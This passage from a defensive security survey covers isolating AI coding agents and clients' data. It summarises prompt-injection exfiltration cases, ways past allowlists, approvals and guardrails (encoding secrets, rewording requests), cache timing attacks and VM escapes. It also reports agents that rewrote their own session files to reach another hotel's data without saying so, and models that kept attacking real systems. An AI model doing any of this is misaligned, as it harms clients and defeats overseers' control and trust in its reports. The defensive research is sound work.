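A person's approval can fail in the same way. In one of Commey's attacks, the agent asks to read a test certificate through a link. After the reviewer approves, the agent points the link at the password file and uses the approval to read it. In another, the reviewer approves a commit that fixes a typo, and the agent adds a back door before committing.

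Commey's remedy is to identify the object before deciding on the request. For a file, the broker follows any links as the kernel would and records the file's identification number. When it later opens the file, it refuses to follow links and compares the file's number with the recorded one. The reviewer sees the real target, so a request that names the harmless link appears as a request for the password file. An approval covers only that object, works once and expires after ten minutes.

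While building the tests and reviewing the code, Commey found eight flaws in the system. Seven were gaps between a name and the object it refers to, which Commey had designed the system specifically to close. In one, a file name could contain text that the sandbox read as part of its own rules, so an agent could widen its permissions by creating a file. Harnesses whose developers weren't looking for such gaps probably have more of them.

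A hard boundary around each project avoids much of the problem. If client B's folder doesn't exist in client A's virtual machine, no name an agent tries there will lead to it. The main exception is a mount that exposes the folder's contents under another name, for example through the hard links that Docker warns about.

### Files that run later

An agent can also get past a boundary without breaking it by leaving a file, such as a hook or an editor task, that the developer's own tools run later. The file doesn't have to be in an obvious place, because Git and Python tools can run programs from folders that only look like repositories or Python environments.

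All eight attacks of this kind succeeded against the allowlist, and the command sandbox stopped none of them. For the Git and Python attacks, Commey played the developer and ran the planted files after the session. The editor and hook attacks needed an interactive program, so for those Commey checked only that the harmful file was where the program would look for it.

The full system blocked three of the eight attacks and held five for review. Its rules cover the files that make a folder executable, whatever the folder is called, so renaming the folder doesn't help the attacker. But someone has to maintain the rules, and a tool that runs another kind of file isn't covered until a rule is added for it. Build scripts and tests are even harder to cover because an agent has good reason to edit them and the developer will run them, so only a review of the changes can catch the harmful ones.

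This type of attack also made up most of what got past the command sandbox when Commey recreated ten publicly disclosed incidents from 2025 and 2026. The allowlist stopped none of the ten. Six succeeded against the command sandbox, and all six either left a harmful file in the project or wrote through a link. The full system blocked seven and held three for review. Commey reproduced how the incidents worked but did not run the affected products.

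A virtual machine with a directly mounted folder has the same weakness, unless the developer opens the project only inside that machine.

### What the full system costs and leaves out

The two attacks that succeeded against the full system sent a secret to a permitted web address. One encoded the secret, and the other split it between two requests, so neither matched the patterns the broker scans for. Commey suggests either tracking where data came from or making sure no cell has both sensitive data and a way to send it out. The system doesn't yet support separate lists of permitted addresses for cells under one broker, so two clients would share a list unless the developer ran a separate broker for each.

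Commey also tested the system on ordinary work. It completed 43 of 46 single operations, with 8 requests for approval, and 4 of 7 longer workflows. The simpler setups completed everything. The full system failed at creating a Python environment and at jobs that needed one program to start another, which include many software builds. A simulated reviewer approved every request immediately, so the experiment did not measure how long real approvals take or how carefully people would read the requests.

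A request that does nothing took a median of 4.0 milliseconds, and starting a program took 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds longer than without the system. These delays are hard to notice next to the time a model takes to respond. The broker handles one request at a time, so a long-running program in one cell delays the others, which is a bigger problem for someone with many projects.

The result of 2 in 74 needs some caution because Commey wrote both the system and the attacks, and some of the attacks test for flaws Commey had already fixed. New flaws kept turning up as the collection of attacks grew. All the attacks ran on one Mac with one small project, and the system has no Linux version. Commey also excluded flaws in the kernel and the sandbox, which are the main way to break a hard boundary. This exclusion matters because in SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark Rashidi cites, capable models found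 and exploited known weaknesses that researchers had put into containers.

### Security settings in real harnesses

Commey's attacks were scripted and ran against imitations of commercial products. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead ran a live model, GLM-5.2, in six real harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. They gave it 23 coding tasks and planted misleading instructions in project files, tool descriptions and outside services. Where a harness allowed it, they ran the tasks with one security setting on and then off, for 2,500 runs in total.

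Attack success here is the share of checks that found a specific harmful effect, not the share of runs. Each setting had its own tasks and attacks, so the rows of the table can't be compared with each other.

| Setting | Attack success, off → on | Task checks passed, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on file paths | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| Network isolation | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
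| Command allowlist | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |

The effect of path limits varied widely between harnesses, which the average doesn't show. Turning the limit on cut attack success from 100% to zero in Codex and from 90% to zero in gptme, an open-source harness. In Claude Code, attack success was 97.5% with or without the limit, and in Qwen Code it barely changed. The attacks persuaded the agent to run helper programs that changed or deleted files outside the permitted area. Codex enforces its limit through the operating system, so the limit also applies to helper programs. A rule that covers only a harness's own file tools wouldn't stop those programs, which may explain part of the difference. However, the Codex result applies only to writing files, not reading them.

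The command allowlist stopped about half of the attacks. In one run, Qwen Code's harness refused to start an unauthorized checking program, but the agent then started it through an allowlisted interpreter. The agent didn't need the program, since it completed the task without it in another run.

The list of forbidden commands did surprisingly well, given that most such lists proved fragile in the research Rashidi surveys. This is probably because Zhu and colleagues chose their attacks in advance, while the earlier researchers searched for ways around each list. A developer who expects a determined attacker should give more weight to the earlier results.

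The researchers also tested approval prompts, with a second model reviewing them in place of a human. When the harness skipped the prompts, attack success rose from 29.2% to 95.6%, and the share of task checks passed rose from 77.1% to 95.4%. A human reviewer might do better or worse than the model.

Network isolation came closest to stopping attacks altogether, but it also caused 162 task checks to fail, 161 of them because the task required a network connection. In one task, the agent had to install a package, and the installation also sent data to the attacker, so blocking the network prevented both the installation and the data leak.

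### Letting approved requests out

Developers often let a program outside the sandbox send approved requests for the agent. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tested how this affects security. They gave small repository tasks to an agent running on a local 8-billion-parameter model and hid malicious instructions in files the agent would read.

The guard is a logical control that checks each tool call before it runs, including the destination of any web request. The sandbox has no network connection and makes protected files read-only. The mediator is a program on the host that sends web requests to destinations the guard approves. In the last setup, the mediator also refuses any upload that contains a complete line from the file of secrets.

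The first set of experiments had 110 runs and the second had 300. A run counted as harmful if a secret reached a server, the agent contacted a forbidden server, or a protected file changed.

| Setup | Harmful runs, first set | Ordinary tasks done, first set | Harmful runs, second set | Ordinary tasks done, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
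| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, with the line check | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox stopped every observed harm, but it also stopped every ordinary task that needed an upload. The mediator made all of those tasks work again. However, it also let secrets through, because the malicious instructions told the agent to send them to an approved server and the mediator checked only the destination of a request, not its contents.

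The line check helped until the agent sent a secret's value without its label, so that no complete line matched. In a separate experiment, encoding the secret also got past the check. The researchers' own detector also missed three encoded leaks, which they found later by decoding the messages.

That separate experiment also used a live model to reproduce the gap between checking a file's name and protecting the file itself. The agent tried to write to a protected file through an alias, and the guard allowed it because it checked only the path in the request. The sandbox blocked the write because the kernel applies the read-only rule to the file itself.

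The sample is small, with each task run only twice per setup on one fairly weak model, and Singh and Srinivasa wrote the tasks themselves. At least half of the attack runs caused no harm even without any control, so the absence of harm in the sandbox runs is not entirely due to the sandbox. Even if the runs were independent, zero harmful runs in 36 would be compatible with a true harm rate of about 8%. The way the mediator leaks doesn't depend on these rates, because any system that approves destinations without checking contents can leak in the same way.

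They saw the same pattern in 80 further runs that paired SafeAgents, a commercial-style guard with a scanner and a model as judge, with NVIDIA's OpenShell sandbox. Errors in the judge made 12 of these runs impossible to score. The two products alone allowed no harm in the runs that could be scored, but the agent completed only two of four ordinary tasks. When the researchers added their own mediator, the agent completed all four, but two attacks succeeded. In both, the agent sent an encoded copy of the entire secrets file.

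Singh and Srinivasa then restricted the contents to a fixed status message, optionally with an encoded copy of one public file. This blocked both attacks, but also both honest uploads, because the agent had written a line break in a slightly different form. All four times, the agent still told the user that it had published the message. A version that accepted several ways of writing the same message let both honest uploads through and still blocked both attacks.

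A rule like this works when the permitted message is known in advance. No list of acceptable contents could cover client A's bug fix, because what it will contain isn't known beforehand. Separate environments would at least keep client B's secrets out of whatever client A's agent sends.

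## Experiments on data held in services that projects share

Suppose the developer has moved client A's and client B's work into separate virtual machines, each with only its own files. Both agents still use the same database, which holds records about both clients, and the same memory service and model provider. These services run on other machines. The hypervisor can allow or block the connection from client A's machine to the database, but it can't read the encrypted requests or restrict the connection to client A's rows. Keeping the two clients' data separate in these services therefore depends on logical access control.

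Most experiments on such controls involve companies that keep many customers' data in one service. Researchers call each customer or department a tenant, which is equivalent to a developer's project.

### Valid requests for the wrong hotel

Baig and colleagues tested their argument about stochastic deputies in September 2026. They gave agents routine work for one hotel, on behalf of a user whose credential covered three. The agents had no database password and had to go through a tool server that did. The researchers compared three versions of the tool for listing reservations:

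- **Hotel field.** The agent names a hotel, and the server checks that the user's credential covers it.
- **Hotel field with an instruction.** The tool is the same, but the agent also has a standing instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data, whoever asks.
- **No hotel field.** The agent has no way to name a hotel in a request. The server reads the permitted hotel from a session file.

The study included 373 trials with eight model configurations from five providers, and its results are based on the server's log instead of the agents' own accounts. In some trials, the user asked for a second hotel's figures to prepare a comparison, which sounds like an ordinary business request. The table shows the results of those trials.

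| Version of the tool | Trials | Agent tried to read another hotel's data | Another hotel's data came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel field | 41 | 26 | 26 |
| Hotel field with an instruction | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| No hotel field | 56 | At least 24 | 12 |

With the hotel field, the server's check worked correctly but blocked no requests, because the user's credential covered every hotel the agents named. The 15 trials without an attempt all came from three versions of GPT-5.6. Several other agents noted that the request might not be authorized but fetched the data anyway.

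Whether these 26 cases were breaches is debatable, since the user was entitled to see the data they asked for. The trials with injected instructions are closer to an attack. The instruction to fetch another hotel's data was either a fake system directive in the user's message or part of a guest's note that the tool returned. With the hotel field, 46 of 132 such trials exposed another hotel's data. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro each followed the fake directive in all 18 trials. Gemini also followed the guest's note in 9 of 18, while GPT-5.4-mini never did. Claude Opus 5 and the GPT-5.6 models followed neither. The server supplied another hotel's data whenever an agent requested it.

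The written instruction seems to have worked perfectly, but the researchers tested it against the comparison request only with Claude and GPT-5.6. The GPT-5.6 models had declined the request even without the instruction, so only Claude's results show an effect. Claude disclosed data in all 18 trials without the instruction and in none of the 18 with it. Even taking all 33 trials with the instruction together, the result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%. Nobody knows how well the instruction would have worked on the models that were easiest to mislead.

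### Agents that changed their own scope

Without the hotel field, no request that named another hotel succeeded. The 12 disclosures happened because the session file was an ordinary text file and the agents had a shell. Seven agents replaced the hotel in the file they had been given, and five wrote a new file and pointed the server to it. Eleven of these agents ran on Gemini and one on GPT-5.4-mini. A user had simply asked for a comparison, with no attacker involved, and none of the 12 agents mentioned in its answer what it had done.

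Baig and colleagues first looked for this behavior by checking whether an agent had used a different session file. This check found only the five agents that had written a new file. To find the other seven, they had to check which hotel was active at each request.

The researchers suspected that shell access explained which agents cheated, so they ran Claude in 15 trials with a shell and 15 without. Claude did not change its scope in any of them. An agent needs write access to rewrite a file, but whether it uses that access depends on the model, and the next version may behave differently. The developer has more control over what the agent can write to than over how the model behaves.

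Some agents also used a session file from a neighboring trial, because the test system kept all the session files in one folder. The server then logged their actions under the trial that owned the file. One Claude trial appeared to have obeyed an injection because another agent had used its session. A log that identifies callers by their credentials will also record the wrong caller when a credential is stolen, so client B's agent could be blamed for something client A's agent did.

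### A signed scope, enforced below the agent

Removing the hotel field therefore works only if the agent can't change the scope some other way. In the full design, the scope comes from a signed token. An identity service lists the hotels the caller may see and adds a digital signature that nobody else can produce. If an agent edits its copy of the token, the signature no longer matches and the server refuses it. On the live hotel system, the server refused all seven kinds of missing or invalid credential that Baig and colleagues tried, including a token with a wider scope and one with no signature. They didn't create a valid token to confirm that the server would accept it.

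A signed token can still be stolen. If client A's agent can read the file that holds client B's token, it can use that token. The virtual machines help protect shared services by keeping the two tokens apart. A proxy that holds the tokens outside the sandbox protects them further.

The design also applies the limit below the agent, either in the database or in the tool server. The database option is stronger. The tool server's account can read only filtered views of the tables, and a query that bypasses them gets an error. In the weaker option, a module in the tool server adds the filter to every query and rejects queries without it, so a programmer can't forget the filter. But the server's account can still read every row, so any code that reaches the database without the module exposes every hotel's data. The live system uses the weaker option because changing the production database needs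 separate approval. The researchers tried the stronger one only on a local copy.

Filters are easy to get wrong even when every query has one. A query for one hotel's reservations may also fetch guests' details from a second table, which a filter on reservations doesn't restrict. The hotels shared a registry of returning guests, and in the worst case 15.72% of the rows in one table pointed to another hotel's record. The design therefore adds the filter to every table in a query. The researchers also found that the server accepted digits from other scripts, such as Arabic-Indic ones, when it read hotel numbers from tokens, so two group names that looked different to an administrator could give access to the same hotel's data.

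After fixing such problems, the researchers used one real account's permissions to query every table the tools may use. No query returned a row from outside the account's hotels. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one account and one arrangement of tables, on a system that the researchers' own organization operates.

The session file in the trials named one hotel, but the token in the full design covers all of the caller's hotels. When a tool needs a single hotel, an earlier tool call selects it from that list. An agent with a three-hotel token could presumably still fetch the figures for the comparison, so client A's agent needs its own token.

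### Searches that rank by relevance

Agents often find documents with a search that ranks them by how closely they match a question. How closely a document matches doesn't depend on whether the agent has permission to read it, so if both clients' documents are in one index, client B's design notes may be the best match for a question from client A's agent.

*Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) tested how often searches of a shared system returned another department's documents. It used three invented departments (finance, engineering and legal) with 100 documents each. Each setup was tested with 300 searches in which a user from one department looked for another's documents. Without a permission filter, 98% to 100% of these searches returned at least one forbidden passage, and with the filter none did. The paper also tested 90 attempts with injected instructions, such as a claim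 to be an administrator.

| Where the agent's loop ran | Injection attempts that leaked, no filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| User's side | 72 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Server | 56 of 90 | 0 of 90 |

The rates without a filter are unsurprising, because nothing in that setup was meant to block the searches. The result with the filter is more useful, because the filter removes forbidden passages before the model receives anything, so it doesn't matter how persuasive the injected text is. The model was GPT-4o mini, which is now old, but a newer one would receive the same filtered results.

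The developer has to run the filter on the search service, not in client A's virtual machine. Filtering on the user's side also gave zero leaks, but only because the software there used the filtered search as intended. A hijacked agent with the right access could call the unfiltered search instead.

Filtering added about 19 milliseconds to a search, most of it for checking the user's identity. It can do much more harm to the quality of results, because some databases find the closest matches first and then remove the forbidden ones. If most of those matches belong to other tenants, little or nothing is left. In a test with artificial data in which the tenants' documents were very similar, such a search found all of the relevant passages in a collection of 100, 10% in a collection of 1,000, and 0.2% in a collection of 50,000. No data leaked, but the search had become useless, which would give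 somebody a reason to loosen the filter. Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that apply the filter during the search, which avoids the problem, as does a separate index for each client.

Their guarantee holds only if the documents have correct ownership labels and nobody has compromised the server. If the developer files one of client B's documents under client A, the filter will let it through. The guarantee also doesn't cover attacks that use a system's response times to infer information.

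### A memory service with a missing check

A shared memory service has the same problem as a shared index, and it usually offers more than one way to get at a record. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service that they built. A single customer account contained four groups of six agents, much as the developer's account might contain several clients. One agent in each group stored two secrets, one for its group and one for itself alone. Each of the 24 agents then tried to get all eight secrets, and the rules forbade 164 of these 192 attempts.

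An agent could search for a record or fetch it by its identifier. The search filtered by the agent's group, but 72 of the 164 forbidden attempts (44%) still returned the secret. All 164 attempts to fetch records by identifier succeeded. The service was supposed to allow these fetches, because the agents used a key that could read everything in the customer account.

The researchers therefore repeated the direct fetch with keys for individual agents. An agent with a low trust level still got a record from another group, although the service's rules reserved such access for higher levels. The service had identified the agent correctly, but its code for direct fetches ignored the identification and checked only that the record belonged to the same customer.

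While the gap existed, any agent in the account that learned the identifier of client B's note could read the note. The identifier worked like a password, but people don't usually treat identifiers as secrets.

The operator fixed the direct fetch a day after the measurements. In a new test, low-trust agents failed all 36 times they tried to read another group's records, while agents with the necessary trust level succeeded all 36 times. The new test didn't cover searches. In a separate experiment, 80 searches by agents from other groups had found nothing those agents weren't allowed to see, so the 44% figure depends on the details of the setup.

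Margalit and colleagues acknowledge that they were evaluating their own product, and that nobody can now reproduce the original low-trust read because the service has changed. They also used only one customer account, so they didn't test the boundary between customers, which is usually the one a provider guards most carefully. The service did check that boundary on every direct fetch, but it lacked a check inside the account. The developer's two clients share one account, so they depend on that inner check.

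### Traces in the model provider's cache

The model provider is also a shared service, even if the developer stores nothing there. Before a model answers a prompt, it computes intermediate values for the prompt's text. Many providers keep these values for a while so that the model can reuse them when a later prompt begins with the same text. This makes repeated prompts cheaper and faster, but the speed reveals that somebody recently sent the same text. In a simulation in *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), the answer to a cached prompt began after 5 milliseconds, compared with 50 for an uncached one.

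An attacker who shares the cache can send guesses at other users' prompts and measure how quickly each answer starts. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, describe PromptPeek, an attack that extends a guess one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and recovered large parts of other users' prompts. *Governing the KV Cache* argues that the published attacks all work because the cache reveals whether a guess was right, and that the attacker's goal determines how many guesses are needed. According to *CacheSolidarity* (2026), the clarity of the signal depends on the length of the shared text, the size of the model, the load on the system and the hardware. An attack that works well in a laboratory may therefore fail against a busy commercial service.

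The simplest defense is a separate cache for each user. *Mirage* (2026) points out that this removes the timing leak between users but also stops them from reusing cached text they have in common, such as a product's standard instructions. It proposes keeping the shared cache and disguising response times once someone's requests look like guessing. Unlike a separate cache, this defense relies on recognizing the attacker.

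The large providers separate caches between organizations, but they differ in how they separate them within one. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes separate caches for each workspace, a subdivision of an organization's account, on Anthropic's own service, Microsoft Foundry and Anthropic's platform on Amazon's cloud. On Amazon Bedrock and the version that Google manages on its cloud, all of an organization's workspaces share a cache. OpenAI lets developers label requests with a cache key for each customer, which it recommends partly to prevent this kind of guessing.

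A developer with one account for both clients can therefore have a shared cache without realizing it. Client A's agent might not need to time responses, because both companies report how much of each prompt came from the cache. Separate workspaces solve this where the provider supports them. OpenAI's cache key is easier to misuse, because it is a field in the request, like the hotel field. If a hijacked agent can write its own requests, it could probably fill in client B's key. A proxy outside the sandbox could set the key instead.

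The danger to client B is probably small compared with the danger from a shared token or memory store. A match confirms a guess but doesn't put any of client B's text into the answer. Commercial caches also require long exact matches. For GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI caches only prompts of at least 1,024 tokens and looks for matches only at certain points. Anthropic requires everything up to a marked point to be identical. These rules should make it much harder to work out a prompt one token at a time, though an attacker who already has most of the text might still confirm the rest.

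### Filtered or separate stores

The developer can keep one database and filter it by client, or give each client a database with its own credential. The two differ mainly in what happens after a mistake. A forgotten filter, an unfiltered second table or a direct fetch with a missing check exposes client B's records in a shared database, but not in a database that contains only client A's.

A filter also protects data only from credentials that are subject to it. Gaire and colleagues describe a 2025 case involving the database service Supabase, where rules kept support staff out of a table of secret tokens. A developer's agent used an administrative credential that bypassed those rules. When the agent read a support ticket with hidden instructions, it copied the secrets into the ticket, where the attacker could see them. Separate credentials for each client would be equally useless if client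 A's agent also had an administrative credential that opened both clients' databases.

Separate stores have their own weak points. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture*, gave three departments their own copies of a model, document databases and credentials. They report that no prompt got one department's data out of another's system, but they don't report how many prompts they tried. They then tried guessed or leaked passwords and got into a database in 2 of 35 attempts. In another test, 2 of 20 log entries visible to a department contained leaked data, because the departments still shared a logging system.

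These numbers are too small to estimate how often such failures happen elsewhere, and the two successful break-ins reflect password strength more than database separation. The logging result probably applies more widely, because logs often contain pieces of prompts and answers. A log shared by both clients can therefore mix their data even if each client has its own database.

Separating everything, as Zhang and colleagues did, is expensive, mostly because of the models. Arceo and Narsing argue that tenants can safely share a model if each prompt contains only what its user may see. The developer can therefore keep one model provider for both clients and separate only the database, the search index, the memory store and, where possible, the caches.

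None of these studies ran the same attacks against a filtered store and a set of separate ones. The zero leaks through Arceo and Narsing's filter and the 2 in 35 break-ins come from different attacks on different parts of a system, so they don't show that filtering is safer. The case for separate stores rests mostly on their design, because fewer checks have to work every time. It is strongest when the projects have no reason to share records, as with clients A and B. A hotel company whose managers regularly compare properties needs queries that cover several hotels, and for that work it has to rely on a filter or copy the permitted figures into another store.

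## Incident and vulnerability reports

Researchers choose the attacks in an experiment, so the results depend partly on what they thought of trying. Reports from products in use also cover failures nobody planned for. An incident report describes something that happened, while a vulnerability report describes a flaw that someone has shown could do harm, often without a real victim. Both are useful for assessing project isolation because they can show whether a boundary existed and whether it held. Sometimes nothing stood between the agent and what it reached, and sometimes the boundary held but the agent sent data out through a channel the rules permitted. In a few cases the boundary itself broke.

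### No boundary in the way

In February 2026, Anthropic ran a phishing exercise on its own staff. A researcher emailed an employee what looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Most of the prompt was routine setup work, but one step told the agent to read the file holding the user's Amazon cloud keys, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt. The agent sent out the keys in 24 of 25 repetitions.

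Anthropic's defenses in the model check whether an action fits what the user wants. Here the user had entered the instruction, so the defenses had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file and network access would have worked. Regardless of who wrote the instruction or why, an agent that can't open the key file has nothing to send, and if it can't contact the attacker's address, the keys stay on the laptop.

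"Only" may be slightly too strong, because a harness could also ask for approval before any command touches a key file. But an employee who trusted the email might well approve the command. Claude Code's command sandbox would probably have stopped the upload, but not stopped the agent from reading the file. The 24-in-25 figure applies to one prompt and doesn't measure how often employees fall for such emails.

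After the exercise, the researchers shared the working prompt on Anthropic's internal Slack, and a colleague pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The researchers then added a unique marker to the discussion so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

A malicious repository can act even before the developer gives the agent a task. Claude Code takes some of its settings from a file in the project folder, so that everyone working on a repository gets the same setup. Anyone who can change the repository can change these settings. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, describe three ways to exploit this, all of which Anthropic has fixed.

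| What the project's settings could do | When it happened | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a hook | After the user accepted the prompt asking whether to trust the folder, with no further warning | July 2025 | August 2025 |
| Start a local MCP server, and with it any command | Before the user could read the trust prompt | September 2025 | September 2025 |
| Send the user's Anthropic API key to an attacker | Before the user answered the trust prompt | October 2025 | December 2025 |

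Anthropic fixed the hook flaw by making the warning clearer, and the other two by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before starting servers or contacting the network. The protection still depends on the prompt appearing and on the user answering it well. NVD's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026) records a later flaw in which the prompt didn't appear. A malicious repository could point to a folder that the user had already trusted, and Claude Code then ran the repository's hooks without asking. The attacker had to know or guess the folder's location. If a developer had trusted client B's folder, a hostile repository for client A could have pointed to it and run hooks without a prompt. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.84.

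A virtual machine for client A, with the harness inside, would keep a malicious hook away from client B's folder. It would not prevent use of the stolen API key, which works from anywhere. Donenfeld and Vanunu found that a key gave access to every file stored in its workspace, including other developers' uploads. The service normally blocks downloads of uploaded files, but they got around this by having Claude copy them. If a developer used one workspace for both clients, a malicious repository from client A could therefore expose client B's uploads, whatever machine the harness ran on. A separate workspace for each client would have limited the loss.

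A boundary can also be missing when everyone involved believes it is there. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reviews 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the real systems of three outside organizations. The models had been told in their prompt that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open, so they didn't need to defeat a sandbox.

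In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was real and kept going. A newer research model stopped when it realized the same thing. Anthropic cautions against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents. Even good judgment by a model is a poor substitute for closing the connection. The company acknowledges that checking every internet path before the tests could have prevented the incidents. According to Business Today's *Anthropic resumes Claude testing after real world hacks*, outside evaluators must now use sealed sandboxes, stress-test them and monitor the models continuously.

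A developer with two clients can easily run the same check from inside client A's virtual machine by trying to open client B's folder and to contact an address that the egress rules should block.

### Files sent to an approved address

In January 2026, Cowork's virtual machine worked as designed but did not prevent files from leaking. The security company PromptArmor demonstrated the leak two days after Anthropic released the product as a research preview. In PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a user connects a folder of confidential property documents and then uploads a file that contains hidden instructions. The agent follows them and, without anyone's approval, uploads the largest document it can find to the attacker's Anthropic account, using an API key that the attacker put in the instructions.

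The virtual machine blocked most of the internet but had to allow Anthropic's API because Cowork needs it. The egress proxy let the upload through because its destination was on the allowlist. PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a small model, for the main demonstration, but a similar attack on the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 also worked.

Anthropic says it had thought of the allowlist as a list of safe destinations, and now considers each entry to grant access to every function available there. Allowing the API also allowed uploads to anyone's account. Singh and Srinivasa's mediator leaked for the same reason.

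The fix is a new proxy that inspects traffic to Anthropic's API and passes only requests that carry the token issued to the session's virtual machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's request. An agent that gained administrator rights in the virtual machine might therefore be able to interfere with the proxy.

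Anthropic had earlier warning of the flaw. PromptArmor credits the security researcher Johann Rehberger with finding it in claude.ai before Cowork existed, and says that Anthropic acknowledged it without fixing it. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) dates the discovery to October 2025, but places the flaw in Claude Code. In both accounts, Anthropic released Cowork with a new virtual machine but left the existing flaw in the list of permitted destinations.

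The virtual machine limited the damage to the connected folder, so client B's files would have been safe if the developer had connected only client A's folder.

### Private code in a public repository

Local separation protects data much less when the data is on GitHub and one token gives access to all of it. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this in May 2025 in *GitHub MCP Exploited*. They set up an account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private ones, and posted a malicious issue on the public one. They asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The agent read the private repositories and published details from them, including the user's salary and a plan to move to South America, in a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public repository.

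The attack used GitHub's own MCP server but didn't exploit a bug in it. Heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the server works through the user's account, so the agent could see whatever the user could. Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but Milanta and Beurer-Kellner note that many choose to always allow tool calls.

A separate virtual machine for the public project would have made no difference, because the token would still have let the agent fetch the private repositories from GitHub. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner recommend giving an agent access only to the repositories it needs. They also propose a rule that limits each session to the first repository it uses. Their company sells software that enforces such rules. The rule would have blocked the demonstration, but it works by checking tool calls, so an agent with a shell and a copy of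 the token could bypass it. The agent could not bypass a token restricted to one repository, because GitHub enforces that restriction.

GitHub has since added several defenses, none of which narrows the token's access. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began scanning tool calls that involve public repositories for passwords and keys. The scan would presumably miss a salary or a travel plan. That December, GitHub (2025) announced that the server would remove invisible text from issues and pull requests by default, which stops hidden instructions but not visible ones. It also introduced an optional Lockdown mode, which keeps the agent from seeing text in public repositories written by people who don't have permission to change the code. This blocks the original attack, but it also prevents the agent from reading bug reports from the public, which may be why the developer wanted an agent.

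Lockdown mode later proved to have its own flaw. Docker's *CVE-2026-48529* describes how a server shared by several people checked everyone's access with the credentials of whoever had connected first. The server could then accept an outsider's text as trusted, and if the first user's token expired, the check stopped working for everyone. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644 · Github · Github Mcp Server* (2026) dates the report to June 2026 and lists versions 0.22.0 to 1.1.1 as affected. Baig and colleagues worried about the same kind of mistake with reused database connections. Running a separate server process for each user would have prevented this, even though the rule being checked was a logical one.

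In July 2026, the security company Noma Labs showed that private code could still leak this way through GitHub's newer Agentic Workflows, in an attack known as GitLost. According to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), the attack was possible because the workflow could both read other repositories in the organization, including private ones, and post public comments. GitHub's guardrails blocked the malicious request at first, but a slight rewording got past them.

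SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* treats the leak as a flaw in the product, while Expert Insights emphasizes that the workflow had too many permissions, against GitHub's advice. The second description is more useful to someone with two clients, because they can stop the leak by removing either permission, without waiting for a better guardrail. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, Noma Labs said that no code change could fix the problem and proposed a warning in the documentation about sharing keys between repositories. GitHub had not added the warning when the article appeared.

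### Boundaries that broke

Anthropic reports that standard hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp proved dependable in its own products, while the proxy it built itself failed. The failures it describes date from February 2026 or earlier. Two reports from summer 2026 weaken the case for relying on the standard components. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models being tested in July got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August, Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reported that GPT 5.6-Cyber, a model with strong hacking skills, escaped from an ordinary virtual machine three times when a tester asked it to.

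On a developer's laptop, it once seemed fairly safe to assume that the enforcing layer had no exploitable flaw, because finding a new way out of a virtual machine took rare expertise that few attackers would use to get client B's source code. A capable agent can now do much of that work within hours, and an attacker who hijacks one may gain that expertise too. Containers call for at least as much caution, because an agent in a container already uses the host's kernel.

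Neither case closely resembles a coding agent that has read a malicious issue. Trail of Bits used a specialized model, gave it the explicit goal of escaping and let it work for hours. OpenAI's models were running with reduced safeguards. In a later test, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack its surroundings could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions. This is reassuring about everyday use, but developers use hard boundaries so that they don't have to depend on how the model behaves.

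The practical response is to give the agent less to attack. Trail of Bits also ran the model against Firecracker's more minimal virtual machines, and in the one attempt it made, the model crashed the host computer but didn't escape. The tester thought more time might have changed the result, and a crash would also interrupt every other project on the machine. Still, Firecracker was much harder for the model, which supports Anderson's old argument for keeping the enforcing mechanism small.

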